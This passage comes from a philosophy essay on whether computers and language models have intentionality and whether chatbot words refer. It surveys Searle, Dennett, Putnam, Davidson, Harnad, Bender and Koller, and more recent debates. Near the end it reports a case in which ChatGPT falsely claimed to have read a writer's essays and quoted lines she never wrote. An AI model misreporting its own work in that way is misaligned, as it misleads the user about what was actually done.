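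Searle replied that the Chinese answer proves nothing, because the symbols mean nothing to anyone in the room. He also complained that the only reason to believe in a second mind is that the program gives the right answers, and whether that is enough is the question in dispute. This is fair, and McCarthy seems to concede that something more is needed when he mentions "certain other conditions". The systems reply therefore shows that Searle hasn't proved his conclusion, but it doesn't show that the room understands anything.

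Searle thought the reply implied that his stomach understands too, since we can describe a stomach as processing information and running a program. Functionalists have a good answer, which is that nothing in a stomach plays the role of a belief that the hamburger was burned. Such a belief would contribute to many different answers about the man, the bill and the tip.

Searle's argument asks us to imagine something complicated, though Dennett (1987) remarked in *Fast Thinking* that Searle kept insisting it was very simple. A language model that uses all of its trillion parameters does about two trillion steps of arithmetic for each token, which is a word or part of one. A man who did one step a second would need over 60,000 years to produce a single token. Searle only needs this to be possible in principle, but the scale is a reason to distrust our sense of what such a system would lack.

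### Putting the room inside a robot

The robot reply matters more for Holt, because it adds the relations to objects that his selective-response criterion requires. In this reply, the program controls a robot that has a television camera, arms and legs, and can walk about and hammer nails. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* explains that the reply rests on the idea that symbols get their meaning from the agent's causal relations to the things they apply to.

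Suppose the robot guards a farmyard and sounds an alarm when it sees a hawk. It could pass the tests that would show a hen is responding to a hawk, for example by turning off the alarm after a closer look at a model hawk.

Searle says none of this makes a difference. He imagines himself in a room inside the robot. Some of the Chinese symbols he receives now come from the robot's camera, and some of those he hands back move its limbs, but he doesn't know this. He follows rules as before and never sees a hawk. He concludes that the robot has no intentional states and moves about only because of its wiring and program. If he is right, no amount of selective response to an object is enough for having it in mind.

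He adds that anyone who makes the robot reply gives up strong AI, because they accept that thinking takes more than manipulating symbols. Holt can agree, since he never equated thinking with manipulating symbols.

Holt would also say that the man's ignorance doesn't show what the robot knows. On Holt's view the knower is the body, and the man inside the robot is more like one of its nerves. A hen's optic nerve doesn't know anything about hawks either. Holt could add, as he did about Bethe's ants, that explaining the mechanism does not rule out a mind, and that the wiring and program are how the robot has the hawk in mind. These replies don't prove that Holt's criterion is correct, but the robot counts against it only if we already think that having a hawk in mind takes more than responding to it.

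Searle thinks behaviour can be evidence of intentionality but never constitutes it. He says we would find it "irresistible" to credit a robot with intentionality if it behaved just like a person and we knew nothing else about it. We would change our minds on learning that a formal program explained everything it did. He thinks we are right to credit dogs and monkeys with intentional states because we can't otherwise make sense of what they do, and because their bodies are made of the same sort of stuff as ours.

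### Fodor and the right kind of cause

In a commentary published alongside Searle's article, Fodor agreed that running a program is not enough for intentionality, but he thought the right causal connections between symbols and things might supply what was missing. A man in the robot's head who passes on every signal by looking up rules is a very strange way to connect them, and Fodor thought Searle had shown only that this connection is the wrong kind.

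Searle replied that the same thought experiment works for any connection. We can link the symbol for egg foo yung to the dish in whatever way we like, and the man will still not know what the symbol means. He could work it out if he became aware of the link, but then his understanding would depend on that awareness and not on the link alone. So, Searle argued, a causal link gives a symbol meaning only if it produces an intentional state, which is something more than the symbol and its cause.

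This seems to ask too much, because people think about egg foo yung without being aware of the causal link between it and their own brain activity. If a state had meaning only when someone inside interpreted it, brain states would need an interpreter too, and so would the interpreter's own states. Searle avoids this regress by saying that the brain's biology produces intentionality directly, as other biological processes produce milk. But he does not explain how, just as Fodor could not say in 1980 which causal connections were the right ones. Fodor later tried to identify them with a theory on which mistakes depend on correct responses and not the other way round.

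### A drinks machine in Panama

Unlike most of Searle's critics, Dennett accepts that the intentionality of artefacts is derived and argues that ours is derived too.

Dennett starts with a drinks machine that someone ships from the United States to Panama. In the United States, a quarter puts the machine into a state he calls Q, which we can read as "quarter here now". A metal slug of the right size and weight also puts it into Q. We count the second case as a mistake only because the machine's makers and owners wanted it to detect quarters, and nothing else makes it a quarter detector rather than a quarter-or-slug detector.

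In Panama, quarter-balboas put the machine into the same physical state. For Dennett, what the state means the first time this happens depends on why the machine is there. If the local Pepsi-Cola franchise holder chose it because it accepts quarter-balboas, its first acceptance is already correct. If it arrived by accident, its first acceptance means nothing, though the state will acquire a new meaning as soon as somebody notices that the machine is useful and puts it to work.

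When Dennett suggested discussing such an example with Fodor, Fodor answered that it was irrelevant, because Searle was right about artefacts like that. Fodor, Searle and Dretske could all accept that there is no deeper fact about what the machine's state means, but they would not accept this about a person. Suppose that Jones, who has known horses all his life, suddenly finds himself on a planet of "schmorses", which look just like horses but are a different species, and sees one. They would say there is a fact about whether he mistakenly believes it is a horse or correctly believes it is a schmorse, even if nobody can find out which. Dennett thinks we should treat Jones as we treat the drinks machine, because there is nothing further to discover once we know his history, his surroundings and what his states are good for.

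### A robot built to guard a sleeper

Dennett tells a story to persuade people who find this hard to believe. You want to see the twenty-fifth century, so you plan to sleep in a refrigerated capsule until 2401. The capsule needs power and protection for over 400 years. You could put it in a building, but someone might run a motorway through the site. So you put it inside a giant robot that can move away from danger and look for energy.

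You will be unconscious, so the robot has to make its own plans. If other people have had the same idea, it will have to compete or form alliances with their robots. It will adopt goals that you never thought of, and some of its projects may last a century. Another robot might persuade it to abandon you. It can also monitor its own states and tell people how it interprets those states.

If artefacts can have only derived intentionality, the intentionality behind all this planning is borrowed from you. Dennett replies that people are in the same position as the robot. In 1976 the biologist Richard Dawkins described animals as "survival machines" that natural selection built to preserve their genes, because genes can't protect themselves. If the robot's intentionality is derived because it exists to serve you, ours is derived too, because we exist to serve our genes. According to Dennett, a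 shopping list in someone's head has no more original meaning than one on paper.

This chain of borrowing ends in natural selection, which does not think about anything. Dennett welcomes this, because it explains how meaning could have arisen from something that has none. He also accepts that it leaves some questions about meaning without an answer. Many animals, from fish to people, have nerve cells that respond to patterns with left-right symmetry. Almost nothing in nature looks like this except another animal facing you. The cells' activity could be about symmetry, being watched, or predators, rivals and mates. Dennett thinks that when the facts about what a mechanism is for support several answers equally well, none of them is the true one. If so, there might be no right answer to whether the frog's state represents small dark things or food, which Neander and Shea disagree about.

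Dennett's story is a good answer to anyone who thinks that having a maker is enough to rule out original intentionality, but it treats two kinds of derivation as one. A map is about Paris only because people read it that way. The robot's states come from the sleeper's design, but they go on guiding the robot while the sleeper is unconscious and nobody is reading them. Our own thoughts, which come from natural selection, also guide us without anyone reading them. The robot and the sleeper therefore share something that the map lacks, and we could just as well conclude that both have original intentionality. Whether we call their intentionality original or derived hardly matters for the question about machines, because either way having a maker does not set machines apart from people.

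### What Searle and Dretske say in reply

Searle distinguishes intrinsic intentionality from observer-relative ascriptions of intentionality. "I am hungry" reports a real state of mind, whereas "*Es regnet* means that it's raining" only reports how German speakers use some words. In Searle's view, talk of a thermostat's beliefs is like the German example. Observer-relative meaning requires observers who already have minds, so not all meaning can be observer-relative.

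This is a good argument against the view that all aboutness depends on an observer. But Dennett derives our aboutness from natural selection, which is not an observer. In later work Searle argued that functions are observer-relative as well. Hearts pump blood, and animals die when their hearts stop, but he thinks we add our own interest in survival when we say that pumping is what hearts are *for*. If so, there are no purposes in natural selection for us to inherit. Defenders of teleosemantics would reply that hearts exist today because hearts pumped blood in the past, and this is true whatever anyone is interested in.

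Dretske's position is closer to Dennett's than Searle's is. In 1985 he agreed with Searle that computers lacked something essential, because what their symbols mean has no effect on what the machines do. For example, if everyone began using the numeral "4" to mean seven, a calculator would print the same figures as before. But Dretske thought that learning could change this. He told Dennett that an artefact could acquire original intentionality, though not at the moment it was made. The sleeper's robot might acquire it in its first days or years of service, as its states came to control its movements because of what they indicated.

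Dennett objected that if learning can give a state meaning, evolution should be able to as well. A newly hatched cuckoo pushes the other eggs out of the nest without having learned to, and there is a reason why it does this, even if the cuckoo couldn't think of it. Dretske was willing to say there are no innate beliefs.

Their disagreement makes little difference to current AI. Programmers supplied Schank's program with its information about restaurants, so it was natural to say that any meaning in it came from them. Nobody assigns a meaning to each state of a language model, because training produces those states. If training counts as the right kind of learning, a trained network is a much better candidate for original intentionality by Dretske's standard than the programs Searle was writing about.

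### Are minds and machines really alike?

Nanay (2006), in *Symmetry between the intentionality of minds and machines*, argues that Dennett has misunderstood how natural selection works. He gives two reasons.

The first comes from the philosopher Elliott Sober. Suppose an animal has a son and a daughter, and only the daughter has a useful new trait. The son dies young. The daughter survives and has a daughter with the same trait. The granddaughter has it because a mutation arose in her mother and she inherited it. Her uncle's death made no difference. Sober concludes that selection removes animals but does not explain the traits of those that remain. Other philosophers, including Neander, think that selection over many generations does help to explain them. Nanay accepts that this dispute is still open, and that selection might at least explain why a trait is common in a population, which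 could be all that Dennett needs.

Nanay's second reason does not depend on Sober's. If someone designs a corkscrew to open bottles, then opening bottles is the function of that corkscrew, and of any others made to the same design. But nobody selected *your* heart for pumping blood. Natural selection favoured your ancestors' hearts, so your heart inherits their function only if it is the same type of thing. Nanay asks what makes two things the same type, and considers three answers:

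- They have the same function. This is circular, because function is what we are trying to explain.
- They have the same shape or structure. But a fish's heart is a single pump with one auricle, a crocodile's has two separate ventricles, and a malformed heart is still a heart.
- Copies of the same genes code for them. But this is also true of an eagle's wing and the foreleg of an ancient amphibian, which are different types of thing.

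We could try to save the third answer by counting only recent copies. Nanay replies that the eagle's eye and the ancient amphibian's eye *are* the same type, although they are as far apart in time as the wing and the foreleg. "Recent" would then have to mean one thing for eyes and another for limbs, and we could decide which only by looking at their functions. He concludes that a programmer's design is enough to explain what a computer's states are for, but natural selection is not enough to explain what ours are for, so a computer's intentionality is derived in a sense in which ours is not.

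This difficulty seems less serious than Nanay suggests. To find out what an eagle's wings are for, we needn't decide whether an amphibian's foreleg is the same type of thing. We can look at the eagle's ancestors over the last ten thousand generations, say, and ask what their forelimbs did that helped preserve them. The answer is flying, and the same period gives the right answer for eyes. If Nanay's objection succeeded, it would threaten every theory that bases function on evolutionary history, including Millikan's. Nanay emphasises that his argument does not show that computers can't think, or even that their intentionality differs from ours.

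### Doing without the distinction

Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, rejects the distinction between original and derived intentionality for people and machines alike. Choi begins with the rulebook in Searle's room. The people outside could ask for the product of any two numbers, and no finite book could list all the answers. So the book must contain a method that works for numbers its authors never thought of. Choi measures how far a system depends on methods of this kind by its "intelligence density":

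*I* = log *N* / *C*

where *N* is the number of independent outputs the system can produce and *C* is the length of its full description. A table of single-digit products has 100 entries of about 7 bits each, so *I* is log₂ 100 / 700, or about 0.01, and it falls as the table gets bigger. A method for multiplying numbers of any size has a fixed length, while *N* has no limit, so *I* has no limit either. Choi says that such a system *knows* multiplication. On this account, intentionality is nothing more than the existence of a finite rule that gives correct and independent outputs across a whole domain, and it does not matter whether the rule is in silicon or in a brain.

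This account separates a rulebook that calculates from Block's lookup machine. But it also implies that a short multiplication program has intentionality, and it does little to explain what the program's states are about. Choi describes the account as a competing framework rather than a refutation of Searle on his own terms. Searle could accept every number in it and still ask whether the numerals mean anything to the system.

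### Meaning that depends on experience

Wilensky noticed that Searle's thought experiment works just as well for states that are not about anything. Suppose the man in the room runs a program that simulates someone who is anxious about nothing in particular. It is hard to believe that anything in the room feels anxious. Wilensky concluded that Searle's argument had nothing to do with intentionality as such, and that people are reluctant to attribute mental states to the room because it seems to have no experiences.

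Searle thinks intentionality and consciousness are linked. As early as 1979 he said he believed that only beings capable of conscious states can have intentional ones, though he did not know how to prove it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* points out that someone who rejects this link can hold that a program creates understanding without creating consciousness.

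Around 1990 Searle offered an argument for the link between consciousness and intentionality, based on the fact that a thought presents its object in one way rather than another. A man who has never heard of H₂O can want water without wanting H₂O. Searle argued that the man's behaviour cannot make his desire a desire for water rather than H₂O, since whenever he reaches for water he also reaches for H₂O. A description of his nerve cells does not settle which he wants either. But when he is conscious of wanting water, he is aware of it *as* water. Searle concluded that an unconscious state can be a belief or a desire only if it is the kind of state that could become conscious.

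The claim about behaviour is too hasty. A thirsty man who knows no chemistry will choose a bottle labelled "water" over one labelled "H₂O". Searle could answer that this choice shows what the man wants only if we already know how he understands the labels. Chisholm made the same point against defining mental states one at a time, but it leaves open whether we could define them all together.

The American philosophers Terence Horgan and John Tienson gave a different argument in 2002. They held that conscious thought has a character of its own, inseparable from what the thought is about. For example, we can hear "the chicken is ready to eat" as being about a hungry bird or a cooked one. The sounds are the same, but the experience of understanding them changes. Horgan and Tienson argued that anyone whose experiences were exactly like yours would share a basic kind of content with you, even a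 brain in a vat that had never come across a chicken. They allowed that other content, such as whether a thought is about H₂O or Twin Earth's XYZ, depends on the thinker's surroundings.

On this view, relations to objects can help determine *which* thing a conscious being is thinking about, but they can't make something without experiences think. Two farmyard robots might respond to the same hawks and have the same history, but if only one were conscious, only that one would be thinking about hawks. No test of behaviour or relations could settle which one. Such tests might still provide evidence if behaviour is a good sign of consciousness. It is a good sign in people but a weak one in chatbots, because they learned to talk about experience from what people wrote.

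### What the view costs

The first problem concerns ordinary beliefs. A woman in a dreamless sleep still believes that Paris is in France, and she rarely thinks about it even when she is awake. Searle can say that her belief is a brain state that can produce a conscious thought. Others who base intentionality on experience might say that her belief gets its content from the conscious thoughts it is connected with. But then most of people's beliefs have only borrowed content, which is awkward for a view that many find attractive because it protects original intentionality.

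Other states can't become conscious. When people look at a tree, their brains work out its distance partly from small differences between the images in their two eyes, and nobody is aware of doing this. Some patients with damage to the visual part of the brain insist that they see nothing in one area, yet they can often point to a light there. Psychologists explain these abilities by states that represent distances and positions, and they explain some illusions by errors in such states. Searle has to say that these states only behave *as if* they were about something. This is consistent, but the explanations seem to work because the states carry information that can be right or wrong, so Searle needs another way to describe their errors.

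Accepting this view also means giving up what Holt and Perry valued most, the idea that outsiders can discover what a creature has in mind. Searle thinks we can still do this with dogs, because their bodies are like ours. A robot with silicon chips might behave like a dog, but we could not infer from its body that it had beliefs. To decide whether it did, we would need to know which physical processes produce experience, and nobody does. Searle's argument does not settle this, because it is about programs, and a computer that runs a program also has physical properties of its own. Searle says that whether something other than a brain has the right properties is an empirical question, like whether photosynthesis could happen without chlorophyll.

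## Do a chatbot's words refer to things in the world?

Searle wanted to know whether anything in a computer understands, but we can also ask about the words it produces. If a chatbot writes "Madrid is the capital of Spain", the sentence seems to be about Madrid, whatever is happening inside the computer. Philosophers call the relation between a name and the thing it stands for reference. Words and speakers can both refer, but not always to the same thing. Someone who means Lisbon but says "Madrid" by a slip of the tongue has used a word that refers to Madrid, although he was trying to refer to Lisbon.

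### Talking about apples

In *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), Putnam imagined adapting Turing's game to find out whether a hidden partner uses words to refer to things, as people do. He called this the Turing Test for Reference, and he argued that a machine could pass it without referring to anything.

Putnam's machine has no sense organs or limbs, so it can only exchange text. It talks well about apples but could not recognise one. People's talk about apples is connected to apples through perception and action. Seeing an apple leads someone to say "There's an apple", and saying "I'll buy some apples" leads them to go to the shop. Putnam called the rules behind these connections language entry rules and language exit rules, respectively. The machine has only rules that lead from words to other words. Putnam compared its conversation to an ant's track that happens to look like a drawing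 of Winston Churchill but does not depict him.

The ant would have left the same track if Churchill had never existed. Putnam admitted that the machine is a little different, because its programmers had seen apples and would presumably have written a different program in a world without them. He thought this connection was too weak to matter, because the machine would go on producing sentences about apples exactly as before if every apple disappeared.

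This applies Holt's method of taking things away to a whole vocabulary instead of one response. But requiring a speaker to recognise the thing can't be quite right. Putnam said in the 1970s that he could not tell an elm from a beech, yet his word "elm" referred to elms because other English speakers could tell the difference and he could rely on them. So a machine's failure to recognise apples doesn't show that its word "apple" fails to refer. Putnam's argument must be that, unlike him, the machine has no connections of this kind for *any* of its words.

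### Seeing the speaker and the dog

A second argument comes from "Turing's Test", an essay of 1990 that Davidson's *Problems of Rationality* (2004) reprints. Turing's interrogator had to decide which of two hidden partners was the machine. Davidson thought this distracted from the nature of thought, because clever tricks might fool the interrogator, and even a pebble wired to a terminal would get a score (the interrogator might take its silence for a bad mood). He therefore kept only one partner and asked whether the interrogator could tell if it was thinking. His argument can be set out like this:

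1. The interrogator has only the partner's words to go on, so she can tell that it thinks only by telling that it means something by them.
2. She can tell that it means something only if she can tell what it means.
3. What it means depends on how its words connect with things in the world.
4. The conversation does not show her these connections.
5. So the conversation cannot show her that it thinks.

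Davidson accepts that a machine's sensible answers in good English are no accident, and that thought must be responsible for them. But the thought may have been that of a programmer who understood English and gave the machine rules for stringing words together.

Davidson thinks the interpreter needs to observe the machine, its words and the things around them both, so that she can see whether it says "dog" because of dogs. Holt would agree, since nobody could discover that a hen was responding to a hawk by watching only its beak. Davidson also agrees with Holt that it is acceptable to judge from the outside, but he objects that Turing's test lets the interrogator observe too little.

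Davidson differs from Holt in thinking that what a speaker's words mean depends on her past. Suppose a woman learned the word "dog" from animals that look exactly like dogs but are not, which Davidson calls "cogs". She now meets her first dog and says, "That's a dog." By Holt's criterion she is responding to the animal in front of her, and nothing in her response shows a mistake. Davidson thinks that her word applies to cogs and that she is mistaken. An engineer could likewise give a computer a camera and a program that prints "That's a dog" whenever a dog is in view. Davidson sees no reason to think that this computer means anything by the sentence, because it has had no past dealings with dogs. An interpreter can usually assume that a person has the right history, but she would have to find out about a machine's history or watch the machine long enough to observe one.

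He does not conclude that machines can't think. A language model also doesn't fit his example neatly, because nobody wrote it a rule for using "dog". It acquired its use of the word through a long history, but that history mostly involved sentences about dogs rather than dogs themselves.

Kuczynski (2005), in *Davidson on turing*, calls Davidson's reasoning fallacious. He accepts that causal links between a thinker and an object sometimes matter, but he does not think a machine's lack of them shows that it can't think. The third step of the argument seems much more plausible for "dog" than for "seven", since people think about the number 7 although it has never caused anything.

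Logical words may need even less contact with the world. On one theory, what someone means by "and" depends only on how they reason with it. They infer "*A* and *B*" from *A* together with *B*, and they infer both *A* and *B* from "*A* and *B*". A language model can follow this pattern. In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Anandi Hattiangadi and Anders Schoubye reply that an electrical circuit can follow it too, yet a lamp that lights only when two switches are on does not mean "and". They conclude that the pattern gives "and" a meaning only if the sentences it joins already have one. If they are right, a machine whose other words mean nothing can't give its logical words meaning by following the pattern.

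### Horses, stripes and zebras

Harnad's symbol grounding problem is about the same missing connections. He imagined two people trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. One who speaks English might succeed, as codebreakers sometimes do, because they can already connect English words with things. But someone with no first language would go from one definition to the next for ever.

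In the same 1990 article, Harnad proposed a solution. A system first needs an internal likeness of what its senses detect. It then learns which features of that likeness distinguish, say, horses from everything else, and attaches the name "horse" to whatever has those features. Once it has learned some names this way, it can learn others from definitions. A child who can pick out horses and stripes, and is told that a zebra is a horse with stripes, can recognise a zebra the first time she sees one.

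Holt's criterion would suit the first stage of this process, since the basic words depend on selective responses to things. It could not account for a word like "unicorn", because nobody has ever responded to one, but the second stage can. Anyone who can pick out horses and horns can understand "a horse with a horn" and would recognise a unicorn if there were one.

Harnad therefore wanted to replace Turing's test with a Total Turing Test, in which a robot must match people in what it does with objects as well as in what it says. This is close to what Davidson asked for, though he would also want to know the robot's history. Searle would object, as he did to the robot reply, that a robot could pass without understanding anything.

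### An octopus on the cable

In 2020 the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made a similar argument about language models. In their thought experiment, two people are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and knows no English, but it becomes extremely good at predicting what each person will send next. Then it cuts the cable and starts answering in place of one of them.

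For a while nobody notices. When the remaining islander describes a catapult she has made for throwing coconuts, the octopus can reply that it sounds like a great idea, because similar replies followed similar messages in the past. Then a bear attacks her, and she asks how to defend herself with only some sticks. The octopus has no idea what bears or sticks are. Its pretence fails because, as Freire and colleagues explain, a good answer now requires connecting words with circumstances that the octopus can't observe.

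The story relies on Bender and Koller's definition of meaning as a set of pairs (*e*, *i*), where *e* is an expression and *i* is what a speaker intends to communicate with it. Understanding *e* means working out *i*, which is usually about something other than language, such as a bear. A system that receives only the expressions therefore has nothing from which to learn the pairs. This is the same argument Putnam made, applied to training instead of programming.

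The story suggests both that the octopus will eventually give itself away and that it never understood anything, even before then. The first suggestion has turned out to be a poor prediction about language models. Current chatbots give sensible advice about bears, though they had the advantage of learning from millions of people's writing, including plenty about bears, while the octopus had only two people's chat. The second suggestion still stands, because it doesn't require the octopus to fail. Putnam thought his machine referred to nothing even though it never gives itself away. But anyone who was persuaded by the octopus's failure now needs a different reason to deny that a chatbot understands.

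Freire and colleagues also point out that the argument assumes a particular view of meaning. Some linguists hold that a word's meaning consists in its relations with other words, and a language model has learned a great deal about those relations. This view may explain some of what people know when they know a word, but it is less helpful for explaining reference. People on Earth and on Twin Earth relate "water" to "rain", "thirst" and "river" in the same ways, although they are talking about different liquids.

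### Photographs and tools

In their second example, Bender and Koller imagined a model trained on a huge amount of Java code but never shown what any program does when run. They thought it would be unfair to ask such a model to run a program and report the result.

A coding agent has a much stronger claim to refer to things than a chatbot does, because it can run the program and see what happens. If it reads an error message and writes "There is an error in line 40", it has followed something like one of Putnam's entry rules. If it writes "I'll delete line 40" and does so, it has followed an exit rule. Putnam's reason for denying that a machine refers therefore does not apply to the agent, at least for words such as "file", "line" and "error".

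Many models now also accept images. A model that can say "That's an apple" when shown a photograph of one can, in one sense, recognise apples, so its words no longer connect only with other words. With suitable tools, it could also order apples from a shop. If all the apples disappeared, it would find every shop out of stock and would not go on talking exactly as before.

Images also help Davidson's interpreter. She can point her phone's camera at a dog, ask the model what it is, then turn the camera towards a cat. She, the model and the animal are then in something like the three-way relation that Davidson thought interpretation required. The model also has some relevant history, because dogs caused the photographs of dogs in its training data. Coelho Mollo and Millière would add that pairing words with pictures is not enough unless training also gave the model's states the function of tracking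 dogs.

A photograph still gives a model less contact with an apple than a person can have, because the user chooses what to photograph and the model can't bite the apple to check that it isn't wax. No camera or tool can put a model in contact with Napoleon, so if its word "Napoleon" refers to him, it must do so in some other way, as ours does.

### Borrowing a name

The philosopher Matthew Mandelkern and the linguist Tal Linzen argued in 2024 that language models can borrow reference from the people whose words they learned. Hattiangadi and Schoubye, who disagree, illustrate the argument with a student called Lucy, who reads on an unreliable website that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. Kurt Gödel actually proved it. Lucy had never heard of Peano, an Italian mathematician, and believes nothing else about him. When she repeats the claim to her teacher, she says something false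 about Peano, not something true about Gödel. Her word can't refer to Peano because she could recognise him or because she believes something true about him, since she can't and doesn't. It refers to him because she got it from people who used it to refer to him.

Mandelkern and Linzen say the same of language models. They argue that the words in a model's training data have histories of meaningful use, in reply to Bender and Koller, who had described that data as mere form. The word "Peano" appears in the data because people wrote about Peano. The signals on the octopus's cable have such histories too, so on this view the octopus's word "coconut" referred to coconuts, even though the octopus could not have recognised one.

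This criterion is still relational but very different from Holt's. Lucy doesn't have to respond to Peano, or to anything that distinguishes him from other mathematicians. Her word is connected to him through other speakers, and to trace that connection an investigator would have to find out where she got the word.

Borrowing a name's reference may require an intention, however. The American philosopher Saul Kripke, who did much to develop this view of names, said that someone who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to a pet aardvark is not using it to refer to the emperor. He thought that a speaker must *intend* to use the name with the same reference as the person she heard it from. If so, a model without intentions can't borrow a name's reference. Mandelkern and Linzen answer that any such intention must be very slight, since hardly anyone who uses a name could describe the intention. They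 also say they know of no clear argument that a model lacks it.

One way to look for deference is to see how a speaker takes correction. If her teacher says that the website was wrong, Lucy will withdraw what she said about Peano rather than insist that by "Peano" she meant whoever proved the theorem. She lets other people's use of the name settle whom she was talking about. A chatbot can do this too, at least within a conversation, so it shows some of the behaviour that makes us think Lucy is deferring to others.

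The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod reaches a similar conclusion from Millikan's theory, without relying on intentions. Coelho Mollo and Millière used teleosemantics to ask what a model's internal states are about, while Grindrod applies it to the model's words. For Millikan, a word has a function in the same way that a heart does. English speakers have kept using "It's raining" because it has often helped them and their hearers when there was rain. A new use of the sentence belongs to the same family, so it is true if it is raining and false if it isn't. According to Freire and colleagues, Grindrod argues that a language model produces words by exploiting a mapping between its internal states and the world, and that its words therefore have truth conditions. Freire and colleagues object only to also crediting the model with a mind, because we can't tell from Millikan's theory whether the model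 uses the mapping intentionally.

### A bat in the window

Hattiangadi and Schoubye think all these accounts leave out the speaker's intentions. They argue that a use of a word has meaning only if the speaker has the right intentions, that language models do not have them, and that a model's outputs are therefore meaningless.

In their main example, a woman called Sita says, "A bat is stuck in the window." English has two words spelled "bat", one for a flying mammal and one for a piece of sports equipment. Suppose Sita thinks she sees the mammal, but everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat. They will naturally take her to mean the cricket bat, and on that reading her sentence is true. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that what she said was false. If that is right, her intention decided which word she used, even though her listeners had good reason to think she was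 using the other.

They find the same thing with pronouns. In "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses", "she" and "her" could each refer to either woman. They think only the speaker's intention can settle which is meant. More generally, any set of marks could mean something else in another language, so they argue that every speaker needs at least an implicit intention to use words according to certain conventions. This intention need not be conscious. Sita has it if her concept of a flying mammal leads her to say "bat".

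Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue, for several reasons, that a model couldn't have implicit intentions of this kind. The first is that a model represents the letters "bat" by the same list of numbers whichever word they spell. As with the name "Muhammad", this is true only at the start of the model's processing. In *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, Stone and Stojnić (2026) explain how a model comes to separate two words with the same spelling, such as "racket". During training, a model predicts better if it represents "racket" one way near "tennis" and "serve", and another way near "din" and "banging". There is good evidence that models learn to separate word senses like this. So a model may well have different states for the two kinds of bat, and one of them may lead it to write "bat".

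Another reason is that engineers can train the same kind of network on proteins or brain scans. Hattiangadi and Schoubye conclude that a network has no way of knowing whether its numbers stand for words or for the brain activity of a fish. But nerve cells use much the same kind of signal for sights, sounds and smells, and nobody concludes from this that people can't tell what their nerve signals are about. What a signal is about depends on how it is connected with everything else.

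They also mention that a model picks each piece of text partly at random, so it may answer truly one time and falsely another, whereas Sita chooses among different ways of saying what she believes. This is a better point, but it counts against a model that answers a question inconsistently, not against one that varies only its wording.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye think chatbot text is meaningless, but people clearly learn from it, so they have to explain how. They say that readers pretend, usually without noticing, that a competent speaker wrote the text. They call the result "ersatz" meaning. Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether any mammals can fly, and it answers that a bat can. On their view, there is no fact about whether "bat" here means the animal or the sports equipment. Readers choose the animal because that makes the answer relevant and true.

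This is hard to accept if the conversation continues. The chatbot will mention wings, caves and insects, not willow and linseed oil, and if the reader asks how much a bat costs, it will probably point out the confusion. Only the animal reading of "bat" correctly predicts these replies. An interpretationist would take this as a fact about what the chatbot's word meant. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could answer that the pattern shows only which pretence works best, but they would then need to explain why Sita's similar pattern of behaviour shows something more.

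### Saying what nobody meant

Stone and Stojnić describe the whole debate as a conflict between three claims, which can't all be true:

1. What chatbots write is meaningful.
2. Words are meaningful only if whoever produces them has communicative intentions.
3. Chatbots have no communicative intentions.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye reject the first claim, Stone and Stojnić reject the second, and Cappelen and Dever, who think that ChatGPT has a mind, reject the third.

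They think there are strong reasons to accept the third. To have a communicative intention is, roughly, to want one's audience to come to believe something by recognising that one wants them to. Developers train chatbots to produce text that scores well on a model of people's preferences, and nothing guarantees that this will lead a chatbot to value getting any particular message across. A chatbot asked whether *P* or *Q* is right might just favour answers that begin with "Yes". Stone and Stojnić don't think search results or other tools help, because these limit what a chatbot writes without making it any better at recognising what the user needs to know. Tools can therefore strengthen the case that a machine's words connect with the world, but they do little to show that it has communicative intentions.

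They reject the second claim because people often say things they do not mean. Suppose a doctor writes "Don't forget the test at 4pm" to remind his child about a school test, but accidentally sends it to a nurse, who tests a patient at four. The doctor did not mean that, but the nurse can fairly say that she followed his instructions, and it would be bizarre to tell her that the message had no meaning. Or suppose a quiz contestant wants to say that cats belong to the family Felidae, but says "rats" instead. He will lose the point because he has said something false about rats.

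Stone and Stojnić say that the process that produces a word, not the speaker's intention, determines which word the speaker has used. Psychologists think that speakers have a mental store of words, and that the idea of a cat activates "cat" along with related words such as "rat". The speaker selects the most active word, which is sometimes the wrong one. That is still the word the speaker has used, and it has its usual meaning because of a chain of uses that goes back to whoever first introduced it. On Stone and Stojnić's account, a language model also selects words from a store that it learned from earlier uses, so its words have their usual meanings too. Wind that blows sand into the shape of the word "Spain" doesn't select from a store of words, so it hasn't produced a word.

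This can also explain Sita's case. She picked the word for the animal from her mental store, so what she said was false. That is the verdict Hattiangadi and Schoubye wanted, but her intention need not be what made her statement false.

Stone and Stojnić treat pronouns in a similar way. One example is "Margaret Thatcher admires Ronald Reagan, and George W. Bush absolutely worships her." People hear this as a mistake, as if the speaker had called Reagan "her", although Thatcher is the only woman mentioned and clearly the person the speaker means. If intentions settled what pronouns refer to, the sentence should sound fine. Stone and Stojnić conclude that rules of the language connect the pronoun with Reagan, because he has the matching position in the first half of the sentence. One can accept this example and still doubt that such rules settle every case, and the sentence about Sita, Maya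 and the red glasses seems to leave the matter open.

They have a practical reason for wanting chatbots' words to mean something. In 2025 the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help her choose which of her essays to send to a literary agent. It told her that it was reading every word and praised the essays, but it had not opened them, and she had not written the lines it quoted. It is natural to complain that ChatGPT told her something false, and only something meaningful can be false. Hattiangadi and Schoubye would have to say that it was false only within a pretence.

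Stone and Stojnić hold that words need little to have meaning. A chess program's moves count as chess moves although the program doesn't intend to follow the rules, and a chatbot's sentences count as English in much the same way. Putnam's machine could then produce sentences that refer to apples even though the machine doesn't refer to anything. If so, Putnam and Davidson can be right about what conversation doesn't show about the speaker even if Mandelkern and Linzen are right about whether the words refer.

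### Marion Starlight

In one kind of case, a machine's words seem to need more than reference borrowed from human writing. Lederman and Mahowald's *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* begins with the view that language models only pass on what people have written, as libraries and photocopiers do. A photocopy of a biography of Shakespeare refers to Shakespeare because the original does, even if someone made the copy by accident and although the photocopier has no beliefs or intentions.

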